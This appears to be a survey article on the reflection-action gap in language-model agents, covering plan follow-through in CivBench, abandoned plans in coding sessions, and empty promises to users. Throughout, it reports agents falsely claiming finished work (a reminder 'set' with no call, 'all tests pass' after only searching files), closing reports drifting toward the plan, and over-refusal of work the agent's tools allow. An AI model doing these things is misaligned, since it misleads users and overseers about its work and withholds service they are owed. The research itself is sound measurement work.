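# The reflection-action gap in language-model agents: knowing an obligation without performing it

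## What the gap is and where it can arise in an agent's loop

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to a program that lets it act outside its text, such as by running commands, editing files, querying a database or sending a message. These agents sometimes write down correctly what they have to do next and then do not do it. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents play the strategy game Civilization VI, reports plans such as "Found second city" that the agents had still not carried out ten turns later. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case in which a chat assistant agrees to remind someone at nine in the morning but will not be running at that time.

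This failure, in which an agent states a concrete obligation or plan in its own text and does not carry it out, is called the reflection-action gap. It is one form of the wider knowing-doing gap, in which a model states or holds a correct belief about a decision and acts against it. The failure harms whoever trusted the text, such as the user of the reminder service, who goes to bed thinking the matter is settled. Most research on the problem appeared in 2025 and 2026, much of it as preprints with small samples.

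### How the loop turns text into action

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds prompts, runs tools and keeps track of state. At its core is the agent loop, which calls the model again and again.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new message. The model then outputs either an answer to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments (for example, to list the files in a folder). If the output contains a call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat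 for hundreds of calls. When the model produces a message without a call, the program shows it to the user and returns control.

Anthropic documents the same cycle for its Claude models, using the example of a request to fix failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and then writes, with no tool call attached, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." That sentence is true, and the log shows the passing test run just before it. But the basic loop would have delivered the same sentence even if no test run had preceded it. GitHub describes the loop of its coding assistant Copilot as "purely mechanical". The program executes whatever the model requests, and the model decides when to stop. Developers can add checks at various points, but without them nothing compares the closing message with the earlier calls.

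A sentence about a future act changes nothing unless a tool call follows it. The loop treats any output without a call as final, so if the model writes "Now I will run the tests" and leaves out the call, the turn ends and the agent loses its next chance to run them.

Whether an agent runs again after its turn ends depends on the deployment. Some agents have a scheduler or an event trigger that starts them again. Many run again only when someone writes to them, and Tang and colleagues note that developers give models a list of tools but almost never tell them whether they will run again. GitHub's documentation also distinguishes the "idle" signal, which means that the agent has stopped processing and is ready for the next message, from the signal that the task is complete. An agent can send the "idle" signal with its work half done.

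Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn, while Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's reply as one turn. Tang and colleagues use the longer sense, which suits the study of promises because a promise should be judged by whether anything is in place to carry it out when control returns to the user. "Turn" has the longer sense here too, except in games, where it means a game turn.

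### What an agent owes, and to whom

A pending obligation is an act that the agent has accepted, planned or received as an instruction, and that is neither done nor released. Theorists of multi-agent systems worked out its parts well before language models could call tools. Tang and colleagues, following Singh (1999) and Fornara and Colombetti (2004), write a commitment as a tuple of six elements:

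c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. For example, suppose a developer asks an agent, "tell me when the build finishes", where a build is the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The agent is the debtor and the developer is the creditor. The condition is that the build has ended, and the action is sending the developer a message. The developer can release the agent by writing "never mind". The developer didn't specify a time window, but a message that arrives the next day would clearly be too late.

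An agent can get any of the six elements wrong. A message sent before φ holds is a false alarm, and one sent after δ has closed is late. People rarely state all six elements, so anyone measuring how often agents keep their obligations has to fill in the missing ones, and those choices affect the measured rate. For example, Andrews and colleagues gave agents ten game turns to carry out a plan, a reasonable choice because the instructions had asked for plans covering the next five to ten turns.

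An agent's obligations can come from instructions, promises or plans. Andrews and colleagues, for example, gave every agent a playbook that advised it to check all players' progress towards victory every 20 turns. An agent that ignores this advice and never mentions it has failed to follow guidance, but there is no reflection-action gap in the strict sense until the agent writes the obligation down as something it will do. Promises and plans both originate with the agent. It owes a promise to the user, but it owes a plan only to itself and can release itself at any moment. The theory covers both, since "commitment" first meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions and only later a relation between agents. Still, an abandoned plan is weaker evidence of failure than an abandoned promise, because the agent may have been entitled to drop it.

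An obligation can also be implied by the situation without anyone stating it. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a memory system that forms intentions from users' evident needs as well as from explicit instructions. The system must cite an observation that supports each intention, and the availability of an action does not count as support. This precaution is sensible because someone must first settle whether an implied obligation existed at all, which also makes this kind the hardest to score.

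Many statements about the future create no obligation. Tang and colleagues exclude statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), offers, suggestions that the user set an alarm, and remarks such as "let me check that" when the tool call follows immediately. Counting all of these as promises would make broken promises seem much more common.

### Five stages and one build

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for carrying out an intention at a later time, or when a cue appears, while busy with something else. Kliegel and colleagues (2002) divided it into forming the intention, retaining it, initiating it at the right moment and executing it. Bei and colleagues applied this division to agents.

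The stages are worth separating because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Jia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Impairment in the Intention Formation and Execution Phases of Prospective Memory*, measured all four in patients with Parkinson's disease and in 27 healthy people of similar age. Participants planned how to tackle six small tasks, took other tests, and then had to start the plan unprompted right after giving their date of birth in a questionnaire. In the healthy group, 24 could recall their plan during the delay, but only 14 started on time. Once they had started, with a hint if necessary, 25 followed their plan. The group was small and the rule for "on time" strict, so the exact proportions mean little, but most of the failures clearly occurred between remembering the plan and starting it.

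Pupillo, Martinovic and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates*, explain that acting on a rare cue is demanding for people because they have to watch for it while working on another task, then break off that task to act. An agent has the further handicap that it sees only what the loop or its own queries put into its prompt, whereas a person may notice a cue in passing.

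Agents need a fifth stage, in which they record truthfully whether they performed the act. Khan (2014), in *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia*, sets out a psychological scheme with a similar last phase, remembering that one has performed the action so as not to repeat it. In the experiments that *Loads and loads and loads* reviews, younger adults tended to claim falsely that they had already responded to a cue, while older adults tended to forget that they had. Someone who forgets having acted may buy bread twice, which *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives as an example of a commission error. The record matters more with an agent, because the user often has no other evidence of what the agent did.

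Suppose the developer's agent has a scheduling tool and a messaging tool, and the loop wakes it whenever a scheduled check comes due. If all goes well, the agent's reply names the right build and condition (formation), and the agent calls the scheduler in the same turn. Tang and colleagues call a promise backed by such a call "anchored". After the turn ends, the obligation remains in both the scheduler's records and the conversation (retention). Ten minutes later, the loop wakes the agent, which queries the build server. If the build is still running, the agent schedules another check and sends no message. If the build has ended, the agent recognises that the message is due (initiation) and calls the messaging tool with the result (execution). When the tool confirms delivery, the agent marks the obligation as done and schedules no more checks (recording).

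The same log looks different when a stage fails:

| Stage | What the log contains when it fails |
|---|---|
| Formation | The agent reports that the build is still running, treats the question as answered, and never takes on the later message |
| Retention | A correct promise appears early on; a later summary of the conversation omits it, and the build never comes up again |
| Initiation | The promise is still in the prompt and a tool result shows that the build has ended, but the agent carries on editing code; or it sends the message while the build is running |
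| Execution | The agent writes "The build has finished, I'll let them know" and no messaging call follows; or the call returns an error and the agent does not try again |
| Recording | The agent writes "I've let you know" with no call behind it; or it sends the message, records nothing, and sends it again after the next check |

The gap is easiest to see at execution, where the sentence appears without the call. Failures of retention and of initiation are harder to tell apart, because the developer gets no message in either case. They differ in whether the prompt still contained the instruction when the build ended. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the loop replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An investigator therefore needs the prompt as the model received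 it, not just a transcript of the agent's replies. The investigator can also ask the agent what it still has to do, much as Jia and colleagues had people recall their plans during the delay, but asking an agent puts the obligation back into its prompt and so also reminds it.

Bei and colleagues point out that issuing an act is not the same as verifying that it achieved the user's purpose. This matters for recording, because an agent may truthfully record that it sent a message when the user has not been told.

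Without a scheduler, the agent can still comply by polling the build server within its turn until the build ends. This works for a short build, but Anthropic lets developers cap the number of passes through the loop, and a run that hits the cap stops with an error and no closing message. If the agent instead says it will report back and ends its turn with nothing to wake it, it has made an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in its tools or runtime can carry out.

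### Failures that look the same from outside

A missing act has many possible causes, and the reflection-action gap is only one of them.

When an agent fails to act correctly, it may not have known what to do. To rule this out, researchers score what the model states separately from what it does. Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had a model calculate a value for each option in a gambling task and then choose, so that they could check the calculation before judging the choice. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports how often the choice was right on steps where the reasoning was right. These comparisons rule out ignorance as the explanation, but a correct statement does not prove that the information influenced the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in a small grid world, found that information relevant to the task could remain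 available inside a model even when it behaved poorly. Its conclusion treats estimating the state of the world, forming a preference and selecting an action as distinct points where an agent can fail.

Inability is easier to check, at least in its crude form, because the list of tools and the facts of the runtime show whether the promised act was possible. For a promise, Tang and colleagues can determine this from a single turn. These facts don't show whether the agent could have used its tools competently. Andrews and colleagues interpret the lapses in their games as deviations from instructions rather than missing capability, since the tools were there and the guidance was explicit. That interpretation is plausible, but it would be stronger with a control run in which the agent performed the same act when told to at that moment.

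An agent that refuses to act says so, and Anthropic's loop records "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. When a permission rule blocks a call, the log records both the attempt and the rejection, which shows that the agent tried to act.

Sensible replanning is the biggest problem in measuring the gap. An agent that planned to settle a tile and found a rival city there should not be marked down for going elsewhere, and Andrews and colleagues concede that their metric cannot separate such cases from poor follow-through. It would help to check whether the world changed in a relevant way between the plan and its deadline, and whether the agent responded to that change in its text or actions. Bei and colleagues' system does part of this by labelling intentions that events have satisfied separately from those that no longer apply. When an agent has promised something to a user, such as watching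 a developer's build, it may have an excellent reason to stop, but it still has to tell the user.

Finally, an agent may break a promise because it gains from doing so. Tang and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which models in strategic settings broke public promises for gain. The natural test is to vary how much the agent gains, since strategic promise-breaking should fade when there is nothing to gain. An agent that forgets to announce a finished build, by contrast, gains nothing from the omission. Reasoning text in which the agent plans to break the promise would be stronger evidence, though its absence proves little.

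### Where the names come from

The term "knowing-doing gap" came into use for language models through work on games and on bandits (gambling tasks in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs). Schmied and colleagues used the term in April 2025 and credited the observation to two 2024 papers, one by Paglieri and colleagues and one by Ruoss and colleagues. Paglieri and colleagues introduced BALROG, a set of games in which models could explain a strategy but fail to execute it.

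"Reflection-action gap" became a defined metric in *CivBench*. Andrews and colleagues extract the concrete commitments from an agent's planning notes and look at the next K game turns. They then compute

RAG@K = (Y + 0.5P) / N

where Y is the number of commitments the agent carried out, P the number it carried out in part, and N the total. The abbreviation is unfortunate, since most people in the field know RAG as retrieval-augmented generation, a way of feeding documents to a model. The direction of the scale can also mislead: an agent that did everything it planned would score 1, so a high reflection-action gap score means a small gap.

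## Plans that agents write down and do not carry out

A score like RAG@K can measure the gap only if agents regularly write down their plans while they work. Andrews and colleagues got such plans from a game.

### A strategy game with a compulsory diary

In Civilization VI, a player builds a civilisation over several hundred turns by founding cities, researching technologies and dealing with rivals, and can win in six ways. Andrews and colleagues gave language models 76 tools for playing it. Some tools change the game, for example by moving a unit or choosing what a city builds, and others return a text description of part of it. The agents see only what they query, so they find out that a rival is about to win only if they call the tool that reports victory progress.

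The study covers 23 complete games from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight each, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi-K2.5 played one. The agents won three games and lost 20. Three wins are too few to show which model plays best, so the study focuses on what the agents did during the games.

Every agent worked from the same playbook and filled in a diary at the end of each turn. In the diary's planning field, agents had to write "Concrete actions for the next 5–10 turns", with specific builds, moves and research targets. A sample entry reads "T88: finish barbarian, move settler east. T89: found city at (15,25)." The entry gives an act, a place and a turn, so anyone with the log can check whether the agent founded the city.

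Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extracted 142 commitments from a selection of these entries. It then judged whether the agent had carried out each one fully, partly or not at all within the next K game turns. RAG@K gives full credit for commitments carried out fully and half credit for those carried out partly. At K = 20, the agent had carried out 54.2% of the commitments fully, 18.3% partly and 27.5% not at all, so the score is 54.2 + 0.5 × 18.3, or 63.4% after rounding.

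A higher score means better follow-through, but subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of dropped plans, because some plans receive half credit. At K = 20, the agents had done nothing about 27.5% of their plans and had failed to complete 45.8%.

| Model | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
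| All three, pooled | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

The ranking of the models means little because the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are also probably too narrow, since they were calculated as if commitments from the same game were independent. Working back from the percentages gives 55 commitments for Claude, 68 for GPT-5.4 and only 19 for Gemini, so Gemini's first place is based on a few diary entries. Kimi's single game provided too little material to analyse.

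### Late plans and abandoned plans

The pooled score rises by 17 points when the window widens from five turns to ten, and by 5.7 points when it widens from ten to twenty. Only the second rise measures lateness, because the agents were planning up to ten turns ahead, and an act planned for the eighth turn is on time if it happens on the eighth turn. After ten turns the score was 42.3 points short of perfect, and the next ten turns made up about 13% of that shortfall. The agents therefore seem to have abandoned most of the acts they had not done by the tenth turn, rather than delayed them.

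Claude is a partial exception, because some of its low score at K = 10 reflects plans it carried out later. It gained nine points in the second ten turns, against about four for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. However, the three columns are not independent, because Andrews and colleagues derived the labels for five and twenty turns from those for ten, using automatic rules, a model's assessment and three manual corrections.

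A fixed window is a crude way to separate late plans from abandoned ones. *How do people plan digitally* (2026), a study of people using a smartphone planning app, separates completed, abandoned and still-open tasks, and treats the open ones as undecided rather than failed. Users marked 77.6% of timed tasks as complete after the intended time, typically by an hour, though part of that hour may be the delay in ticking the box. The same analysis would suit game logs, using the turn on which the agent carried out each plan, if it ever did, without requiring a choice of K.

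### Checks that the agents skipped

The playbook includes a check on victory progress every 20 turns, which matters because a rival can be close to winning without any sign of it on the agent's own part of the map. The agents checked once every 30 to 75 turns. Excluding operational calls such as ending a turn, between 0.96% and 2.13% of each model family's calls surveyed the wider game, including diplomacy and victory progress. That share didn't increase towards the end of the game, when a warning would have been most urgent.

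Andrews and colleagues then examined the 20 defeats. In all of them, the victory tool would have revealed the threat from a rival at least 20 turns before the game ended. In eight, the agent never called the tool during those last 20 turns. GPT-5.4 accounted for four of the eight, Claude for three and Gemini for one. It's unclear how much these lapses contributed to the defeats, since the agents in the other 12 games did check and lost anyway.

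*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, a post by co-author Liam Wilkinson (LiamWilko), describes a game that shows what such a lapse can look like, though it may not be one of the 23. The agent had the strongest trade network on the map and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed, and by then it had no peaceful way to stop France. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons, but France still won.

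Agents sometimes adopted this advice as their own plan but did not act on it. One reported example is "Check victory progress", which agents wrote in their diaries and left undone for ten turns. They are unlikely to have skipped it because their plans changed, since the victory tool is available throughout the game and takes a single call.

### Weaknesses in the CivBench figures

The 142 commitments come from only 27 diary entries in 13 games. Andrews and colleagues chose entries from the early, middle and late stages of play, not at random. They had planned to use 35, but one contained no plan and the labelling model produced unreadable output for seven others, six of which were GPT-5.4's. If those six were unusually long or complicated, GPT-5.4's score leaves out its most demanding plans.

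The labels look sound. One author independently labelled 100 of the commitments and chose the same label as the model for 92. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Errors at that rate cannot explain the 42-point shortfall. The labelling model comes from the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, which might have biased the labels in Claude's favour, but Claude got the lowest score. The check did not cover plans that the model failed to extract.

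A more serious problem is that the diary produces the plans it is supposed to measure. An agent that must fill in a planning field on every turn, for hundreds of turns, may write plans it would never have proposed unprompted, so it's unsurprising if it doesn't carry some of them out. The diary could also improve follow-through, since agents can retrieve old entries with a tool. The authors say they don't know which effect is larger, and they ran no games without the diary that would allow a fair comparison.

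Some of the skipped checks may also reflect the playbook's wording. Earlier versions contained hard triggers such as "IF gold > 500: spend before ending turn". The later version softened these to allow more natural behaviour, and reads "Gold sitting above 500 with no specific plan is usually better deployed." An agent could reasonably treat the softer wording as optional, but the two versions were never compared. Wording is a weaker explanation for the unexecuted plans, because the agents chose those themselves.

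The study also lacks a human comparison. Good players abandon plans too, and without knowing how many they abandon, it's hard to say how far 57.7% is below a sensible level.

### Plans in ordinary coding work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied agents at work instead of using an artificial diary. They drew on a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents in these sessions often announce what they are about to do, either in prose or in a task-list tool. The researchers could recover both a plan and a log of tool calls from 2,646 sessions.

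They sorted planned steps and tool calls into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and everything else. A plan to read a configuration file, update some code and run the tests becomes read, write, execute. The authors then looked for the longest series of planned types that also appears in the log in the same order, allowing other actions in between. For a plan P and a log L, they define

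divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where LCS is the length of that series and |P| is the number of planned steps. If the log contains a read and then a write but no executed command, the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The average across sessions was 0.357. On a related measure, which counts planned types of action that never occurred, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. The closeness of this figure to the 27.5% left undone after 20 turns in CivBench is a coincidence, because the two studies count different things.

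The method uses only six types, and any command counts as "execute", so an agent that planned to run the tests but instead searched for a word in the test files would get credit for the planned step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that had done this kind of search and then reported that all tests passed. The typical log also has 59 actions against six planned steps, so a planned step can easily match an unrelated action, and the method counts even actions that came before the plan. All of this makes the abandonment rate too low.

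Extraction errors could also inflate the rate. The study used a model to extract the plans, and a manual check of 171 extracted steps found that the agent had never stated 33 of them. Such steps could be counted as omissions even though the agent never planned them. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 27.7%, and the study is mainly valuable for showing that agents also depart from their plans when no experimenter has asked them to keep a diary.

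The authors also compared plans with the agents' closing reports. They calculated how much of the sequence of actions in a report also appears in the plan, and subtracted how much of it appears in the log. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, but the result rose with divergence from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55), and the authors conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when agents depart from it.

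That correlation overstates the drift, because part of the correlation follows from the definitions. When the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the result can't be positive. This constraint loosens as the log departs further from the plan. Some real drift may remain, but the study does not show how much.

The reports mention only about one action in eleven, so a developer who reads nothing else will often be unable to tell which planned steps are missing. The paper also includes a count of false claims in the reports, but draws no conclusions from it because the model used to judge the claims agreed poorly with a human (kappa 0.185).

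### Longer plans and newer models

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan for a task and then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent had completed every step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

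In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, between 21.5% and 27.4% of runs passed, depending on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, between 12.1% and 25.4% passed. Agents did better on web tasks, where the highest pass rate was 67.9%.

On the web benchmark Mind2Web, 39.2% of DeepSeek's plans with four or five steps passed, but only 10.0% of those with eight to ten steps did. One missed step fails the whole plan, so longer plans are harder to pass even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each step would complete all of a five-step plan 33% of the time and all of a ten-step plan 11% of the time, which is not far from DeepSeek's results. The decline matters to anyone who needs the whole plan carried out, but it doesn't show that agents lose track of long plans or that the later steps are individually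 more likely to fail.

Oota and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the household runs. The two agreed only weakly (kappa 0.35), and the program agreed with each of them about as well. CivBench's 0.87 is probably higher because it's easier to judge whether an agent founded a city than whether a long series of actions follows a plan. CivBench also compared its labels with only one person's, so it does not show how well two people would agree.

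No one appears to have published CivBench scores for models released since its games in April 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Take It From Here* (2026), a test in which coding agents take over an ongoing project. They must work out from its history which requirements apply to a new request and what state the work is in. With the full history available, GPT-6 Astra delivered everything required for four of the 37 targets (10.8%), and Claude Opus 5.5 for two (5.4%). These agents inherited their obligations from other people's work, and the score doesn't distinguish a forgotten requirement from code that fails. The results show that strong current models often leave inherited work incomplete, but not how often they neglect their own plans.

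### Telling neglect from replanning

None of these measurements distinguishes an agent that forgot its plan from one that decided against it, so some of the departures counted in every figure above may reflect good judgement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no sign that departing from the plan does harm. Developers were as likely to modify the agent's code later when the agent had strayed from its plan as when it had followed it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). The researchers take this to mean that departing from a plan is a normal part of the work, in line with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument from the 1980s that plans are a resource for action and do not control it.

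That reading is reasonable, but later edits are a poor measure of harm. If an agent skips the tests it planned to run, the code may look fine, and the developer may not change it until much later. The confidence interval is also consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software, most of them under instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. The agents followed the plan more closely in runs that resolved the problem. These plans came from the researchers and reflect long-established practice, so departing from them is more likely to be a mistake than departing from a plan that an agent improvised. Difficulty could also explain some of the link, since a hard bug can make an agent both depart from the plan and fail. Some departures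 looked deliberate. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to adapt its approach to the difficulty of the problem.

When Liu and colleagues reminded the agent of its plan every five steps, violations fell and success improved. The reminders contained no new information about the bug. If an agent had dropped a step for a good reason, that reason would still hold after the reminder, and restoring the step should not help. The improvement therefore suggests that at least some of the omitted steps were oversights. Even if agents tend to obey whatever they read last, that alone would not explain why they fixed more bugs.

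CivBench's logs would allow a more direct test because they contain a new diary entry for every game turn. Suppose an agent writes "Found second city" and has not done so ten turns later. If it keeps repeating the plan in the entries between while the settler stands idle and the site remains free, it still holds the intention and is failing to act on it. If the agent writes that a rival has taken the site and names another one, it has replanned. If the plan disappears from the diary without comment, the log doesn't show whether the agent still intends to found the city. A researcher could then restart the game from a saved position, ask the agent what it still intends to do, and see whether it mentions the city. Andrews and colleagues have released their logs, so others could analyze the diaries without playing new games.

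## Promises and completion claims with no tool call behind them

An investigator needs several turns to judge whether an agent has abandoned a plan, but an empty promise, such as the nine o'clock reminder, has already failed by the time the user reads it. Tang and colleagues' test for such promises requires only the agent's reply, its tool calls in that turn and a description of its deployment.

### When a promise is empty

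A promise is feasible if the agent can take actions that would fulfill it when it falls due. Feasibility depends on the agent's tools and on whether it can act after the turn ends, schedule later actions, keep memories between conversations and create tasks for other people.

Tang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of empty promise. In a capability failure, the agent has no means of performing the act. In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running when the act is due. In an agentive failure, another person has to act and the agent has no way to ask them.

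A feasible promise can go unfulfilled if the agent doesn't back it with a tool call. An agent can also report an act as finished without promising it first. If no tool call performed the act, that report is a false action claim.

| Outcome | What the agent has and does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (capability) | No email tool | "I'll email you the summary" |
| Empty (temporal) | No scheduler | "I'll remind you tomorrow" |
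| Empty (agentive) | No way to reach staff | "A colleague will call you back" |
| Unanchored | A scheduler, which it does not call | "I'll remind you at 9 am" |
| Anchored | A scheduler, which it calls | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" |
| False action claim | No call that sets a reminder | "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" |

The user sees only the last column, and nothing in the wording separates the anchored promise from the unanchored one.

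"I can't set reminders" is honest from an agent with no scheduler, but an agent that has one and says this is refusing work it could do. Tang and colleagues call this over-refusal and report it alongside the failure rate, because an agent that refused every request would never break a promise.

The anchoring test checks that the agent called the right kind of tool but doesn't compare the call's arguments with the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day passes.

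### Failure rates with and without tools

The benchmark consists of 293 requests that invite a promise. Some ask for a reminder, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." The rest ask the agent to watch for an event, arrange a callback, deliver something later or remember a fact for next time. Tang and colleagues put each request to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. They separately ran GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI.

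Each model worked in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each had the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a ticketing system that passes work to human staff. All the tools were simulated. In half of the runs, the prompt included no information about what persists after the turn, as in most deployments.

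When the open-weight models had no tools and weren't told whether they had any, 45.9% of their replies failed. Empty promises accounted for 37.2 percentage points and false claims of having acted for the other 8.7. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was lower, at 4.4%, mostly because it told users plainly that it couldn't do what they asked.

| Model | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Promises lacking a call, scheduler | Over-refusals, scheduler |
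|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 17% | 0% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| Four models pooled | 46% | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

The 45.9% figure covers replies to requests that invite a promise, which users rarely make in ordinary chat. Tang and colleagues also searched about 49,000 exchanges from 2023 and 2024 with versions of ChatGPT that had no tools. Their checker flagged 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies, but people who reviewed 49 of these confirmed only seven, which suggests a true rate nearer 0.4 per 1,000. Users probably ask for more now that assistants advertise reminders and monitoring, but nobody has repeated the count on recent logs.

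The rate also depends heavily on what the user asks for. Without tools, the open-weight models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something for next time but only 18.8% of requests to monitor an event. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, including nearly all the memory requests, because real logs contained so few. Templated requests failed 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests adapted from real voice commands and 12.0% for those from customer-support data.

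The checker, a pipeline of model calls and fixed rules, is also biased, because it sometimes labels an honest reply or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Two people who labelled a sample agreed more closely with each other (kappa 0.94) than the checker did with them (kappa 0.70). Even if every flag they disputed was wrong, the failure rate without tools would be at least 31.5%. The problem is therefore real in these small models, though the headline figure is probably too high.

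Giving the agent a tool removed the failures that the tool addressed and few others. With a scheduler, temporal failures almost disappeared, but the models kept promising to send emails and remember things. These promises account for much of the 14.8% failure rate in that setup.

### Promises that a scheduler could have kept

The scheduler setup comes closest to the reflection-action gap, because the agent says what it will do and has the tool for it but doesn't use it. Initially, 16.4% of the open-weight models' feasible promises lacked the necessary tool call. More than half of these were in replies that mainly asked a question, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. An agent waiting for an answer has not neglected anything, so Tang and colleagues excluded those replies, which left 7.6%. The equivalent figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%.

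Tang and colleagues conclude that promises without the enabling call "remain in every model". Their results don't quite support this, since Gemma's rate with a scheduler was 0.0%, but that zero is weak evidence that Gemma is reliable. The published percentages imply that Gemma made only about 23 promises that needed a call, and that two of them lacked one, both in replies that the researchers excluded. An agent that forgot the call 10% of the time would still have about a one in nine chance of making it for all 21 remaining promises.

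Gemma also did worse when prompted as a customer-support agent with the same scheduler. It left 26.3% of its feasible promises without a tool call, but this figure includes clarifying replies and so is inconclusive. Llama left no promises without a call when it had a memory tool, but 9.6% when it had a scheduler. The evidence fits the looser claim that most of these models sometimes promise without calling the tool, at a rate that varies with the tool and the prompt.

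For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0% to 4.0%. A single genuine case would show that the behaviour still occurs in this model. But the interval reaches zero, which means the cases came from only a few requests, and the checker makes enough errors that all of them could be mislabelled.

The checker also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model judged its own replies. Human labellers checked only replies from the open-weight models, so there is no independent check on GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.4%, its 1.2% or its record of no false action claims in 5,860 replies. Self-judging could not easily explain the gap between 45.9% and 4.4%, because the model would have had to miss most of its own failures, but the 1.2% is much less reliable.

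GPT-6.1 Sol may also have had fewer chances to fail. It called the scheduler or otherwise backed the request in 34.8% of its replies, compared with 54.8% for the open-weight models, and it often asked a question first. Asking is sensible when the user hasn't given a time, but the benchmark ends after one turn, so it doesn't show whether the model sets the reminder once the user answers.

### Three fixes and what they cost

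Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models, described here from least to most compute. The first adds a paragraph of facts about the runtime to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second adds a directive card with instructions to call the right tool now, never promise an action the model hasn't scheduled, and say so when no tool can help. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail.

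| Fix | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, scheduler | Change in over-refusals, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Directive card | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

When the agent has no tools, none of the fixes can cause over-refusal, because it can't do anything the user asks. In that setting, giving it only the facts about its situation cut failures by nearly half, which suggests that many empty promises occur because the model lacks those facts.

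When a scheduler was available, the same facts barely changed the overall rate. They included which tools let the model act later, but no instruction to use those tools. The share of feasible promises without a call did not fall and may have risen.

The directive card gives that instruction, yet it barely changed the share of unbacked promises (+0.7 points) and caused the most over-refusal. This is probably because most of the card consists of prohibitions, which a model can obey by declining. For example, a model can satisfy the rule against unscheduled promises either by calling the scheduler or by saying that no reminder is possible. The differences between models fit this explanation. Llama promised freely without tools and used the scheduler most readily when it had one, while Gemma and Qwen declined more often in both situations. A warning about promises may make a model decline more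 in general without improving its judgement about which requests it can serve.

Rewriting the reply can't produce the missing call, because it leaves the turn's tool calls unchanged. If an agent promises a reminder and doesn't set it, the user learns from the rewritten reply that no reminder exists and how to set one. Tang and colleagues conclude that only a change to the model would fix this. Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they never tried sending the agent back to make the missing call.

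The figures for rewriting also likely overstate its benefit, because the same checker selects the replies to rewrite and measures the improvement. When it wrongly flags an honest reply and the model rewords it, the measured failure rate falls even though nothing was wrong. The facts and the card are less affected because they act before the checker runs.

### False claims of finished work

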